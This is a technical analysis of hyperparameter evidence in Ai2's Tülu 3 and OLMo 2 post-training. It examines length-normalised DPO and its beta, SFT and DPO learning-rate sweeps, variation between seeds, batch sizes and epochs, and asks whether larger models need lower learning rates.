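$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

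Ai2's loss takes the division by length from SimPO and keeps the reference model from DPO.

Meng and colleagues argue that the division is needed because text generation roughly maximizes the average log-probability per token, and training should compare answers by the same measure. When they removed the division from SimPO on a 7B Mistral model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The model also started to produce long, repetitive text.

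This only partly supports Ai2's choice. Standard DPO scored 15.1% in the same test, better than SimPO without length normalisation, because the reference model already removes some of the length bias. A long answer has a low probability under both models, and much of this cancels in the ratio. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for standard DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO therefore has less to gain than SimPO from dividing by length.

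### The scale of β

Dividing by length changes the scale of $\beta$, so a normalised $\beta$ of 5 can't be compared directly with a standard $\beta$ of 0.1. For two answers of the same length, the normalised loss is the same as standard DPO with $\beta$ divided by that length. A normalised $\beta$ of 5 therefore equals a standard $\beta$ of 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens, 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.0125 for 400 tokens. If the two answers differ in length, no standard $\beta$ gives the same loss.

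For all but short answers, Ai2's setting constrains the model less than the usual one. A pair has lost most of its influence once the margin reaches 3, where the factor in its gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. For two answers of 400 tokens each, a standard $\beta$ of 0.1 requires a gap of 30 between the total log-ratios to reach that margin, or 0.075 per token. A normalised $\beta$ of 5 requires a gap of 0.6 per token. The model can therefore move eight times as far before the pair loses most of its influence, and how far it actually moves depends more on the learning rate and the length of the run.

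As a result, the same DPO learning rate can mean very different training. *OLMo* uses a DPO learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same as Tülu 3 8B, but with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and three epochs instead of one. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, but all with the standard loss, so its $\beta$ values cannot be compared with Ai2's $\beta$ of 5.

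### Ai2's comparison of preference losses

Ai2 compared several methods before choosing the normalised loss. It started from an early 8B SFT model with an average score of 55.7 and trained the model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. All the runs below used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Loss | β | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
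| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |

Neither these runs nor two runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, improved on the SFT model. The PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. The only gains came from two runs of the normalised loss with $\beta = 5$, one with a single epoch (57.3) and one with a lower learning rate (56.1). Ai2 concluded that the normalised loss was the best method and tuned it further.

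The comparison was uneven, though. The normalised loss had six runs, while standard DPO had only one, which used the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs of the first OLMo. In the runs that differ from the standard DPO run only in the loss and $\beta$, the normalised loss did worse at $\beta = 2$ and 5, equally well at 10, and half a point better at 15. Half a point is not much more than the spread between seeds in the OLMo 2 SFT runs. The normalised loss gained 3.9 points from training for one epoch instead of three, so standard DPO might also have improved with one epoch, but Ai2 published no such run. The results show that the normalised loss can work well, but not that it is better than standard DPO with equal tuning.

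SimPO's results are harder to explain by a lack of tuning, because Ai2 tried a $\beta$ of 2, which is in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, and a $\beta$ of 10, which they found better in some settings. Each SimPO run also made only a twelfth as many updates as the three-epoch DPO runs, and still lost about three or four points. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The different tests may explain part of the disagreement, since Ai2's average also covers mathematics, knowledge, coding and safety, where a model trained without a reference model can lose more.

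The four runs that differ only in $\beta$ are the closest thing to a $\beta$ sweep that Ai2 published for this loss. The score rises with every increase in $\beta$, from 46.8 to 55.7, but the highest value only returns the score to its level before DPO. Three epochs at this learning rate probably moved the model too far, and a larger $\beta$ limited the damage. This would also explain why standard DPO did fairly well, because for answers of more than 150 tokens, a standard $\beta$ of 0.1 constrains the model more than a normalised $\beta$ of 15.

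Ai2 nevertheless chose $\beta = 5$, which came third of the four values, because it gave the best score with one epoch. A $\beta$ of 5 worked at 8B with a short run, but Ai2 published no one-epoch runs with other values, so 10 or 2 might have done as well or better.

### β at the other sizes

Ai2's commands for the Tülu 3 8B, 70B and 405B all specify the normalised loss with a $\beta$ of 5. The 70B and 405B reuse the value from the 8B, and Ai2 published no $\beta$ sweep for either.

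For OLMo 2, the preview card gives the same $\beta$ for the 7B and the 13B. Ai2 also provides scripts to reproduce the DPO stage at these two sizes and reports that the resulting models are roughly on par with the released ones. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a paper from outside Ai2, also treats the normalised loss with $\beta = 5$ as the OLMo setting. It uses this loss for new DPO runs on the OLMo 2 7B, though with 8 pairs per update instead of 128.

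Ai2 has kept $\beta$ at 5 ever since. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists this value for DPO models at 7B and 32B, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists it for another 7B model. For Olmo 3, Ai2 varied the learning rate and the amount of preference data and held everything else fixed, including $\beta$. Because the DPO learning rates of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid were all used with the same loss and the same $\beta$, they are easier to compare with each other than with rates from recipes that used another loss, such as the first OLMo's. However, with $\beta$ fixed, the learning rate has to make up for any error in it. If a larger model needed to stay closer to its reference model, a sweep over learning rates alone would tend to favour a lower rate, which would look like an effect of model size on the learning rate.

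## Learning rates for supervised fine-tuning

Ai2's SFT learning rates differ by up to a factor of ten between models trained with the same loss. We can only tell whether the models needed such different rates by looking at which other rates Ai2 tried and how clearly the chosen ones outperformed them.

### The published sweeps

| Model | Learning rates tried | Chosen rate | Examples in the final SFT data | Seeds |
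|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | not published | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 939,344 | 5 for the final recipe |
| Tülu 3 70B | not published | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 939,344 | 3 for the final recipe |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1, 2 and 3 $\times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 939,104 | 1 at first, up to 4 for the final settings |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1, 4, 5, 7.5 and 8 $\times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 939,104 | 1 at first, up to 4 for the final settings |
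| OLMo 2 32B | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 $\times 10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 866,138 | 1 at first, then 1 more |

For Tülu 3, Ai2 reports only that it found the two rates "after a hyperparameter search". It doesn't list the rates it tried or their scores, and it is unclear whether the search was equally thorough at both sizes. The 8B's rate has some support from the earlier sweep on Llama 3.0, in which $5 \times 10^{-6}$ also came out best, but the 70B's rate has no such support. At 70B, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ may have done badly or almost as well as $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or Ai2 may never have tried it.

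Walsh and colleagues list the learning rates they tried for OLMo 2. At all three model sizes, they tested at least one rate below the best one and at least one above it. This is reassuring, because if the highest rate in a sweep performs best, a still higher one might have done better. The 32B model comes closest to this problem, since the only higher rate tested was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, just 25% above the best one.

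The learning rate multiplies every change to the weights, so the ratio between two rates matters more than the difference, and these ratios are uneven. At 13B, the second-lowest rate is four times the lowest, while the two highest differ by only 7%, probably too little to show up in test scores. The 32B rates rise in equal steps, so the ratio between neighbouring rates falls from 2 at the bottom to 1.25 at the top.

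Because these sweeps used earlier development checkpoints, the winners may also not be exactly the best rates for the final models.

### The gap between the 7B and 13B sweeps

The learning rate chosen for the 7B model, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, is four times the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ chosen for the 13B. This difference is not strong evidence that the larger model needs a lower rate, because the two sweeps do not overlap. The highest rate tried at 13B was $8 \times 10^{-6}$, and the lowest at 7B was $1 \times 10^{-5}$. The sweeps therefore don't show how many points either model would lose with the other's rate.

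The sweeps bound the best learning rate for each model if the score rises to a single peak and then falls as the rate increases, and if noise was too small to change which rate scored highest. Under these assumptions, the best rate is between $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 7B and between $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 13B. These ranges don't overlap, so the best rate is lower for the 13B, by a factor of between 1.3 (from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$) and 7.5 (from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-6}$). The fourfold fall between the highest-scoring rates is one possibility in that range.

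A fourfold fall from 7B to 13B also fits badly with the rate chosen for the 32B. If the best rate follows a power law, it falls by the same factor whenever the model grows by a given factor. A power law through the chosen rates for the 7B and 13B would put the 32B at about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, below every rate that Walsh and colleagues tried at that size. They chose a rate six times as high. So either something other than the number of weights accounts for part of the fall from 7B to 13B, or at least one of the chosen rates is some way from the best.

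The 13B and 32B sweeps are easier to compare because they share three rates: $1 \times 10^{-6}$, $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The 13B did best with $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the 32B with $4 \times 10^{-6}$. By the same reasoning as before, the best rate for the 32B lies between $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This overlaps with the range for the 13B, so a single rate, such as $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, could be the best for both. The 32B did worse with the 13B's rate than with one 20% lower. I would expect so small a change to make little difference, but Walsh and colleagues don't give the two scores. The SFT data also differed slightly. Even so, this is the best evidence in the SFT sweeps that a learning rate can carry over to a larger model.

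### The published scores for the 7B

Walsh and colleagues give individual scores for six SFT runs, all on the 7B with the final model's SFT data. These runs probably belong to the search that led to the preview model, as explained in an earlier section. The summed learning rates below assume a batch size of 128.

| Loss | Epochs | Learning rate | Summed learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
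| sum | 2 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.073 | 49.97 |
| sum | 2 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.073 | 49.74 |
| sum | 2 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.073 | 49.59 |
| sum | 3 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.044 | 49.76 |
| mean | 3 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.044 | 48.25 |
| mean | 2 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.015 | 48.18 |

No two of these runs differ only in learning rate. Among the sum-loss runs, those with the higher rate also trained for two epochs instead of three. Among the mean-loss runs, the one with the higher rate trained for three epochs instead of two. The top and bottom runs trained for the same number of epochs and are 1.8 points apart, but they also used different losses, so the gap can't be attributed to the fivefold difference in learning rate.

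Only the two runs at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ differ in a single setting, and the one with the sum loss scored 1.5 points higher than the one with the mean loss. This gap is large compared with the differences between the three runs at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. However, it doesn't prove that the mean loss is worse when each loss has its own best learning rate, because both mean-loss runs used low rates.

The three runs at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ averaged 49.77, and the sum-loss run at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ scored 49.76. Perhaps the learning rate hardly matters in this range, or perhaps the third epoch made up for the lower rate, though the summed learning rate was still 40% lower. A two-epoch run at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ would have helped separate these explanations.

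This run also comes closest to testing the 13B's learning rate on the 7B. It used a rate slightly below the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ that Ai2 chose for the 13B, and with an extra epoch the 7B did as well as it did at $1 \times 10^{-5}$.

### Variation between seeds

For Tülu 3, Ai2 repeated SFT with several seeds and published the average score for each.

| Model | Scores by seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
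|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8, 59.8 | 59.9 | 0.13 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 71.8, 70.0, 72.6 | 71.5 | 1.3 |

The scores of the three OLMo 2 7B runs at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ have a standard deviation of 0.19, close to that of the Tülu 3 8B runs. The standard deviation for the 70B runs is about ten times as large. This estimate is rough because there are only three 70B runs, and much of the spread comes from the one that scored 70.0. But the other two are still 0.8 points apart, while all five 8B runs fall within 0.3 points of each other.

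It is unclear why the 70B model's average score varied so much. Ai2 averages twelve tests, so a gap of 2.6 points between two runs totals about 31 points across them. The weakest run may have scored much lower on one test or slightly lower on many.

At 8B, the random seed matters much less than the data. When Ai2 removed one part of the SFT data at a time (real user conversations, safety examples, mathematics, or synthetic prompts written for invented personas), the average score fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. A single run is enough to detect an effect of that size at 8B, but at 70B two runs with identical data and settings can differ by more than that.

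This is a serious problem for learning-rate sweeps on large models. Suppose five learning rates are equally good and each gets one run. If the noise is normally distributed, the best and worst runs will differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. That is 0.3 to 0.4 points with the noise of the 7B and 8B models, but 3 points with the noise of the 70B. A sweep at 70B could therefore produce a winner with a large lead even if the learning rate made no difference.

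More seeds would help, but a lot of them are needed. To detect a true difference of $d$ points between two rates, with the difference at least twice its standard error, each rate needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a one-point difference at 70B, this gives 2 × (2 × 1.33)² ≈ 14 runs per rate. Ai2 reports that SFT of the 70B took 64 processors 50 hours, or 3,200 processor-hours, so 28 runs would take about 90,000. SFT of the 8B took only 192 processor-hours, and a single run per rate would be enough to detect the same difference.

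Nobody has published the spread between seeds for the OLMo 2 13B or 32B. If the spread is as small as it is at 7B, the sweeps at those sizes probably identified good rates. If it is closer to the 70B's, the choice between $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at 32B was little better than random.

### Choosing the best seed

Ai2 released the best-scoring run at each size. Its default seed is 42, but its commands for reproducing the released Tülu 3 models use the seeds that scored highest, 123 for the 8B and 456 for the 70B. The preview version of the OLMo 2 7B was also the best of the three runs at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$.

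Releasing the best of several runs makes sense for a developer who wants a good model, but the published score then overstates how well the settings usually work. The 70B model's published SFT score is 72.6, while its three seeds average 71.5. A single run at a new learning rate that scored 72.0 would look worse than Ai2's rate, even though it beat the average at that rate.

The bias is greatest when one learning rate has more seeds than another. If two rates are equally good but one has four runs and the other has one, the rate with four runs has the best run 80% of the time, because each of the five runs is equally likely to be the best. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues ran extra seeds only for the final settings. The extra runs didn't bias the choice of rate if that choice came first, but they do bias any later comparison between the final model's score and the single runs at rejected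 rates. If the final model is the best of four runs, this bias is about one standard deviation.

Giving every rate the same number of seeds removes this advantage, but picking the best run still favours rates whose results vary more. If one rate scores 70, 72 and 74 and another scores 73 three times, the first rate has the best run but the lower average. The average is a better guide for choosing a rate to reuse on another model, because a lucky seed won't carry over.

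Ai2 also tried averaging the weights of runs with different seeds, which is called a model soup. The best soup at 70B combined the weakest run (70.0) with the strongest (72.6) and scored 72.5, above their midpoint of 71.3. At 8B the best soup scored 60.2, against 60.1 for the best single run. Ai2 kept the single runs because the soups were only about as good. Still, the 70B result suggests that a comparison of learning rates might depend less on a single unlucky seed if it used a soup at each rate.

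### How much the learning rate matters at each size

At 7B, the published scores barely change over a fivefold range of learning rates. The run at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ scored 49.76, the best run at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ scored 49.97, and the retrained model at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ scored 50.17. The number of epochs and the tokenizer also changed between these runs, which could have hidden a real effect. But the simplest explanation is that the 7B performs about equally well anywhere in this range. If so, its high learning rate is little evidence that it requires one, and the 13B's rate would probably work for it too.

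The 13B may be more sensitive to high learning rates than the 7B, so the 7B's rate may not suit it. The scores of the released 13B models don't resolve this. When Ai2 retrained the 13B at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate that had won its sweep, the SFT score fell by 0.4 points. Because the tokenizer also changed, the drop is hardly evidence against that rate, but it doesn't support a sharp peak there either.

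The missing experiment would train the 13B with four seeds at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the 7B with four seeds at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, using the final data and the same number of epochs as the released models. If the compute per weight is the same as for the Tülu 3 8B, these eight runs would take about 1,900 processor-hours, less than one SFT run of the 70B. If the 13B lost no more than a few tenths of a point at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the 7B's rate would transfer to it despite the fourfold difference between the chosen values.

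## Learning rates for DPO

Ai2 published some evidence on learning rates for DPO that is missing for SFT. It reported scores for the Tülu 3 70B at several learning rates, and it tried one set of five rates on both the OLMo 2 7B and 13B. Both sets of runs are relevant to the common rule of thumb that larger models need lower learning rates.

### The Tülu 3 70B sweep

Ai2 trained the 70B on two mixes of preference data, starting from an older SFT model than the one it released. The first mix combined UltraFeedback, data based on HelpSteer2 (another public preference dataset), instruction-following prompts written for invented personas, and pairs that include an answer from Ai2's SFT model. Ai2 then used the second mix for the released 70B. The table gives the average scores.

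| Learning rate | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.12 | not tried |
| $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.06 | not tried |

Ai2 tried two of the rates on both mixes, and which one scored higher depended on the mix. On the first mix, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ scored 1.6 points higher than the other rate, and on the second it scored 3.2 points lower. The model size was the same throughout, so it can't explain the reversal. Ai2 chose $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the final model.

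The choice of data also depended on the learning rate. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$ the second mix was 3.2 points better than the first, but at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ it was 1.6 points worse. Ai2 chose the second mix, but it would have preferred the first if it had compared them only at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the learning rate it used for the 8B model.

Some of this could be noise, since Ai2 lists one score per setting and its 70B SFT runs varied a lot between seeds. The DPO runs probably vary less, because the three lowest learning rates on the first mix scored within 0.11 points of each other. A dependence on the data is also plausible, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports one for other models.

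The amount of data may explain much of the reversal. Ai2 doesn't give the size of the first mix, but three of its four parts come to 80,969 pairs in their final versions, and the second mix has 334,302. If the fourth part was small, the second mix was about four times as large, and one epoch on it took about four times as many updates. With a batch size of 128 and the first mix taken as 80,969 pairs, the summed learning rates are:

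| Learning rate | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ (better) | $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ (better) |

The better run on each mix has one of the two middle summed learning rates. If both mixes do best at a summed learning rate of around $2 \times 10^{-4}$, that would produce the reversal even with equally good pairs in the two mixes. But the mixes also differ in content, and six runs are too few to separate the effect of content from the effect of size.

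Ai2 concludes that a learning rate of either $2 \times 10^{-7}$ or $5 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on the mix, is better than a lower one. The scores support this only for $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on the first mix. Ai2 tried nothing higher on that mix, so the best rate for it could be above $5 \times 10^{-7}$. On the second mix, which is the released model's data, Ai2 tried nothing below $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the best rate could be lower.

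### The rates for the Tülu 3 8B and 405B

There is less evidence for the 8B's rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ than for the 70B's. In Ai2's early comparison of preference losses, the three-epoch run with $\beta = 5$ scored 2.7 points higher at $1 \times 10^{-7}$ than at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The best score in that comparison came from a one-epoch run at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but Ai2 published no scores for other rates with one epoch or with the final data. The 8B might have done just as well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

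Ai2 says it lowered the learning rate at 70B because developers commonly use lower learning rates and larger batches for SFT of larger models. This rule of thumb comes from SFT, and DPO uses a different loss and different data. The sweep partly tested the rule because it included the 8B model's rate. That rate was the best one tried on the first 70B data mix, but on the final mix it lowered the score by 3.2 points, so it did not transfer by the definition used here.

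The 8B and 70B were also trained on different preference data. The two mixes share 251,519 pairs. The 8B's mix adds 19,890 pairs from the persona prompts, and the 70B's adds 82,783 pairs with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, which gives the 70B 23% more pairs in total. Ai2 hasn't published a run of either model on the other's mix, so we can't tell how much of the 70B's lower learning rate is due to the model rather than the data.

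For the 405B, Ai2 reused the 70B's learning rate and reports no DPO sweep. DPO raised the 405B's average score from 77.5 to 79.6, so the rate worked, but others may have been better.

### The OLMo 2 sweeps

Walsh and colleagues list the DPO learning rates they tried for every OLMo 2 model except the 1B.

| Learning rate | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | tried | tried | – |
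| $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | tried | tried | – |
| $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | tried | tried | – |
| $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | tried | chosen | tried |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | chosen | tried | tried |
| $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | tried |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | chosen |
| $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | tried |

The sweeps at 7B and 13B are narrow. The highest rate is twice the lowest, and neighbouring rates differ by 14% to 25%. The rates chosen for the two sizes are neighbours, and Walsh and colleagues at first ran one seed per setting. With steps this small, random variation between runs could easily have changed the choice at either size.

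The OLMo 2 paper shows the DPO scores only in a graph of average score against learning rate. According to the caption, the runs started from "a development SFT checkpoint", so the scores are not those of the released models, and the average leaves out safety. Leaving it out could have affected the choice of rate, because DPO lowered the safety score at every size, by 0.9 points at 7B, 4.0 at 13B and 1.9 at 32B. In an average of ten tests, a 4-point drop in one test lowers the average by 0.4 points, which may be more than the gap between neighbouring rates. If higher rates do more damage to safety, including it in the average would have made somewhat lower rates look better.

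The January 2025 retraining allows a rough check on the 7B's learning rate. According to Ai2's early card, DPO raised the preview 7B's average score by 5.0 points and the preview 13B's by 5.3, both at a rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$. According to *OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO*, Ai2's card for the retrained models, the 13B again gained 5.3 points at the same rate, but the 7B gained only 4.0 at $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

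Both models also got the corrected tokenizer, which evidently didn't reduce the 13B's gain. The 7B's smaller gain may therefore come from its higher DPO rate, or from its SFT rate, which Ai2 doubled at the same time. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that the 7B needed a higher rate than the 13B.

### Winners at the edge of a sweep

The rate chosen for the 7B, $1 \times 10^{-6}$, was the highest one tried, so the sweep doesn't rule out that a higher rate would have scored better. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* recommends extending the range in this situation before treating the winner as the best value. Walsh and colleagues report no run above $1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 7B or 13B.

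The 32B's chosen rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ is twice the 7B's and 2.5 times the 13B's, but neither smaller model was tried at that rate. The different search ranges could therefore explain some or all of the apparent rise in the best DPO rate with model size.

We can bound the best learning rates as we did for the SFT sweeps, by assuming that the score has a single peak and that noise did not change which rate scored highest.

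| Model | Best rate lies between |
|---|---|
| 7B | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and an unknown upper limit |
| 13B | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 32B | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The 7B's range includes the 32B's, so the two models could have the same best rate. The 13B's range lies entirely below the 32B's, which suggests a real difference. But the 13B's upper limit depends on a single comparison, between $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$. If noise decided that comparison, the 13B's best rate could be above $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

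One DPO run at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ on each of the two smaller models would have been very informative. DPO of the Tülu 3 8B took 10 hours on 8 processors. If processor time grows in proportion to model size and the number of preference pairs, the two runs would have taken about 280 processor-hours, compared with about 1,200 for DPO of the Tülu 3 70B.

Walsh and colleagues tried three rates below the one they chose for the 32B and one above it, so their choice was not at the edge of the sweep. The released 32B also shows no sign that the rate was too high. DPO raised its average score by 7.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the 7B and 5.4 for the 13B, and improved its score on every test except safety. The 7B and 13B also lost a little on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and PopQA. Walsh and colleagues don't give the 32B's scores at the lower rates, so its larger gain may have causes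 other than the learning rate.

### Other differences between the OLMo 2 models

Even with identical ranges, the OLMo 2 sweeps would not have isolated the effect of size, because several other things changed with it.

The preference data differed at each OLMo 2 size. As it had for Tülu 3, Ai2 included answers from its own SFT models (on-policy answers). For the 7B and 13B, it sampled these from development models of the same size and built a separate dataset for each. It used the same method for the 32B. A stronger model produces better answers, which changes how GPT-4o ranks them against other models' answers and therefore which answers are labeled preferred or rejected.

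The 7B model's dataset had 366,700 prompts and the 13B model's had 377,700, because only the 13B received a set of WildChat prompts with precise instructions. These prompts add 3% to the number of updates, so a 3% lower learning rate at 13B would have kept the learning rate summed over all updates constant, but the chosen rate was 20% lower.

For the 32B, Ai2 also filtered the preferred answers as it did its newer SFT data. The filter removed the mathematics problems mentioned earlier and examples that mention a date cutoff, because those examples seemed to teach models to invent one. Cleaner preferred answers might let a model train at a higher learning rate without learning unwanted behaviors, but Ai2 published no comparison with and without the filter.

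Each model also started DPO from its own SFT checkpoint. A model that SFT changed less may have more left to learn in DPO, which would fit the 32B's low SFT rate and high DPO rate. But this doesn't explain the difference between the 13B and the 32B very well, because their SFT rates are only 20% apart, while the 32B's DPO rate is 2.5 times the 13B's.

Finally, the 32B model's batch size and $\beta$ for DPO are unpublished and may differ from those of the smaller models. A larger batch would mean fewer updates and could require a higher learning rate, regardless of model size.

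### Do larger models need a lower DPO learning rate?

The claim is that the best DPO learning rate falls as model size increases, other things being equal. Each model family has three pairs of sizes with published learning rates.

| Pair | Chosen rates | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | weak support |
| Tülu 3 70B and 405B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for both | cannot decide |
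| Tülu 3 8B and 405B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | cannot decide |
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | weak support |
| OLMo 2 7B and 32B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | cannot decide |
| OLMo 2 13B and 32B | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | contradicts it |

The Tülu 3 8B and 70B support the claim because the 8B's rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ did clearly worse than $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on the 70B's final data. The support is weak because the higher rate did better on the other mix, and nobody has shown that the 8B does better at the higher rate on its own final data. If it doesn't, both models could share the lower rate.

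Neither pair with the 405B can decide anything, because Ai2 copied that model's rate from the 70B.

The OLMo 2 7B and 13B are the only pair for which Ai2 tried the same learning rates. The 7B did better at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the 13B at $8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is consistent with the claim. But the two rates are only 25% apart, and the 7B gained less from DPO after Ai2 raised its rate. In practice, $8 \times 10^{-7}$ may be as good as any other rate for both models.

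The chosen rate doubles from the 7B to the 32B, but the 7B's chosen rate was at the edge of its sweep. The 7B's best rate could therefore be below, equal to or above the 32B's, so the doubling is not a contradiction.

The 13B and 32B are the strongest evidence against the claim. The 32B did better at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ than at $8 \times 10^{-7}$, the 13B's rate, and the two rates are far enough apart that a little noise is unlikely to have reversed their order. Size itself may not have caused the rise, because the data also changed and some settings are unpublished. Even so, a developer following the rule, who started from the 13B's rate and lowered it for the 32B, would have used less than half the rate that did best.

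## Batch size, epochs and the number of updates

Two runs with the same learning rate can move the weights very different distances if one makes more updates. The Tülu 3 70B and 405B models used the same learning rate, but the 405B's batch size was twice as large, which halved the number of updates per epoch.

### Why the batch size doubled at 405B

In the Tülu 3 paper, Ai2 attributes the larger batch to the larger number of processors it used for the 405B, and it reports no sweep over batch sizes. In Ai2's published commands, the effective batch size is the product of the other three numbers in each row:

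| Run | Processors | Examples per processor | Rounds per update | Effective batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 8B and 70B | 64 | 1 | 2 | 128 |
| DPO, 8B | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| DPO, 70B | 64 | 1 | 2 | 128 |
| DPO, 405B | 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 |

Each processor in these runs stores part of the model but processes its own examples. When each processor handles one example per update, 256 processors give a batch size of 256, and the only way to reduce it in this set-up is to use fewer processors.

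Ai2 could not have trained the 405B model on the 64 GPUs it used for the 70B. Training with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. That comes to 6.5 terabytes for 405 billion weights, while 64 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each have only 5.1 terabytes. The model would have fitted on 128 GPUs, leaving about 29 gigabytes on each for everything else, so a batch size of 128 may have been possible, but training would have been slower.

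*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* shows how to avoid such a change in batch size with smaller models. Its largest SFT run, on a 14B model, needed 16 processors instead of 8, so the researchers cut the accumulation rounds from 16 to 8 to keep the batch at 128. Ai2 could not do the same for the 405B because it had no rounds left to remove. The 405B's batch size therefore resulted from the hardware and is not evidence that larger models do better with larger batches.

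The Tülu 3 paper gives inconsistent batch sizes for DPO of the 70B model, which the commands also help settle. The 70B command uses 128, and Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B DPO*, which covers all three model sizes, lists the same value. The larger batch size in the paper's text is probably wrong.

For DPO at 8B, Ai2 raised the batch size from 32 in the early trials to 128 in the final run, and published no comparison of the two. The preference data also grew, from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs in its usual version, to a final mix of 271,409 pairs. One epoch is about 1,900 updates on UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32, and about 2,120 on the final mix at 128. The larger batch roughly offset the larger dataset, so Ai2 used the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a similar number of updates in both cases. With a batch size of 32, the final run would have made about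 8,500 updates, and the same learning rate might have been too high.

### Evidence on the number of epochs

Ai2 tested different numbers of SFT epochs in the same early experiments where it compared sum and mean losses, using Llama 3.0 and the Tülu 2 data. Two epochs gave the best average score. Ai2 had used three for the first OLMo, based on small pilot experiments.

Whether two epochs are also best for the Tülu 3 data depends on why a third didn't help on the Tülu 2 data. If the model gains little from seeing an answer a third time, the result should carry over to other datasets. If the model had already had enough updates, the result may not carry over, because the Tülu 2 data is only about a third as large. At the same batch size, two epochs on the Tülu 3 data give more updates than five on the Tülu 2 data, so in that case one epoch could have been enough.

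Comparing different numbers of epochs requires a separate run for each. The halfway checkpoint of a two-epoch run can't substitute for the end of a one-epoch run, because the learning rate is still at about half its peak, whereas in a one-epoch run it would have finished decaying.

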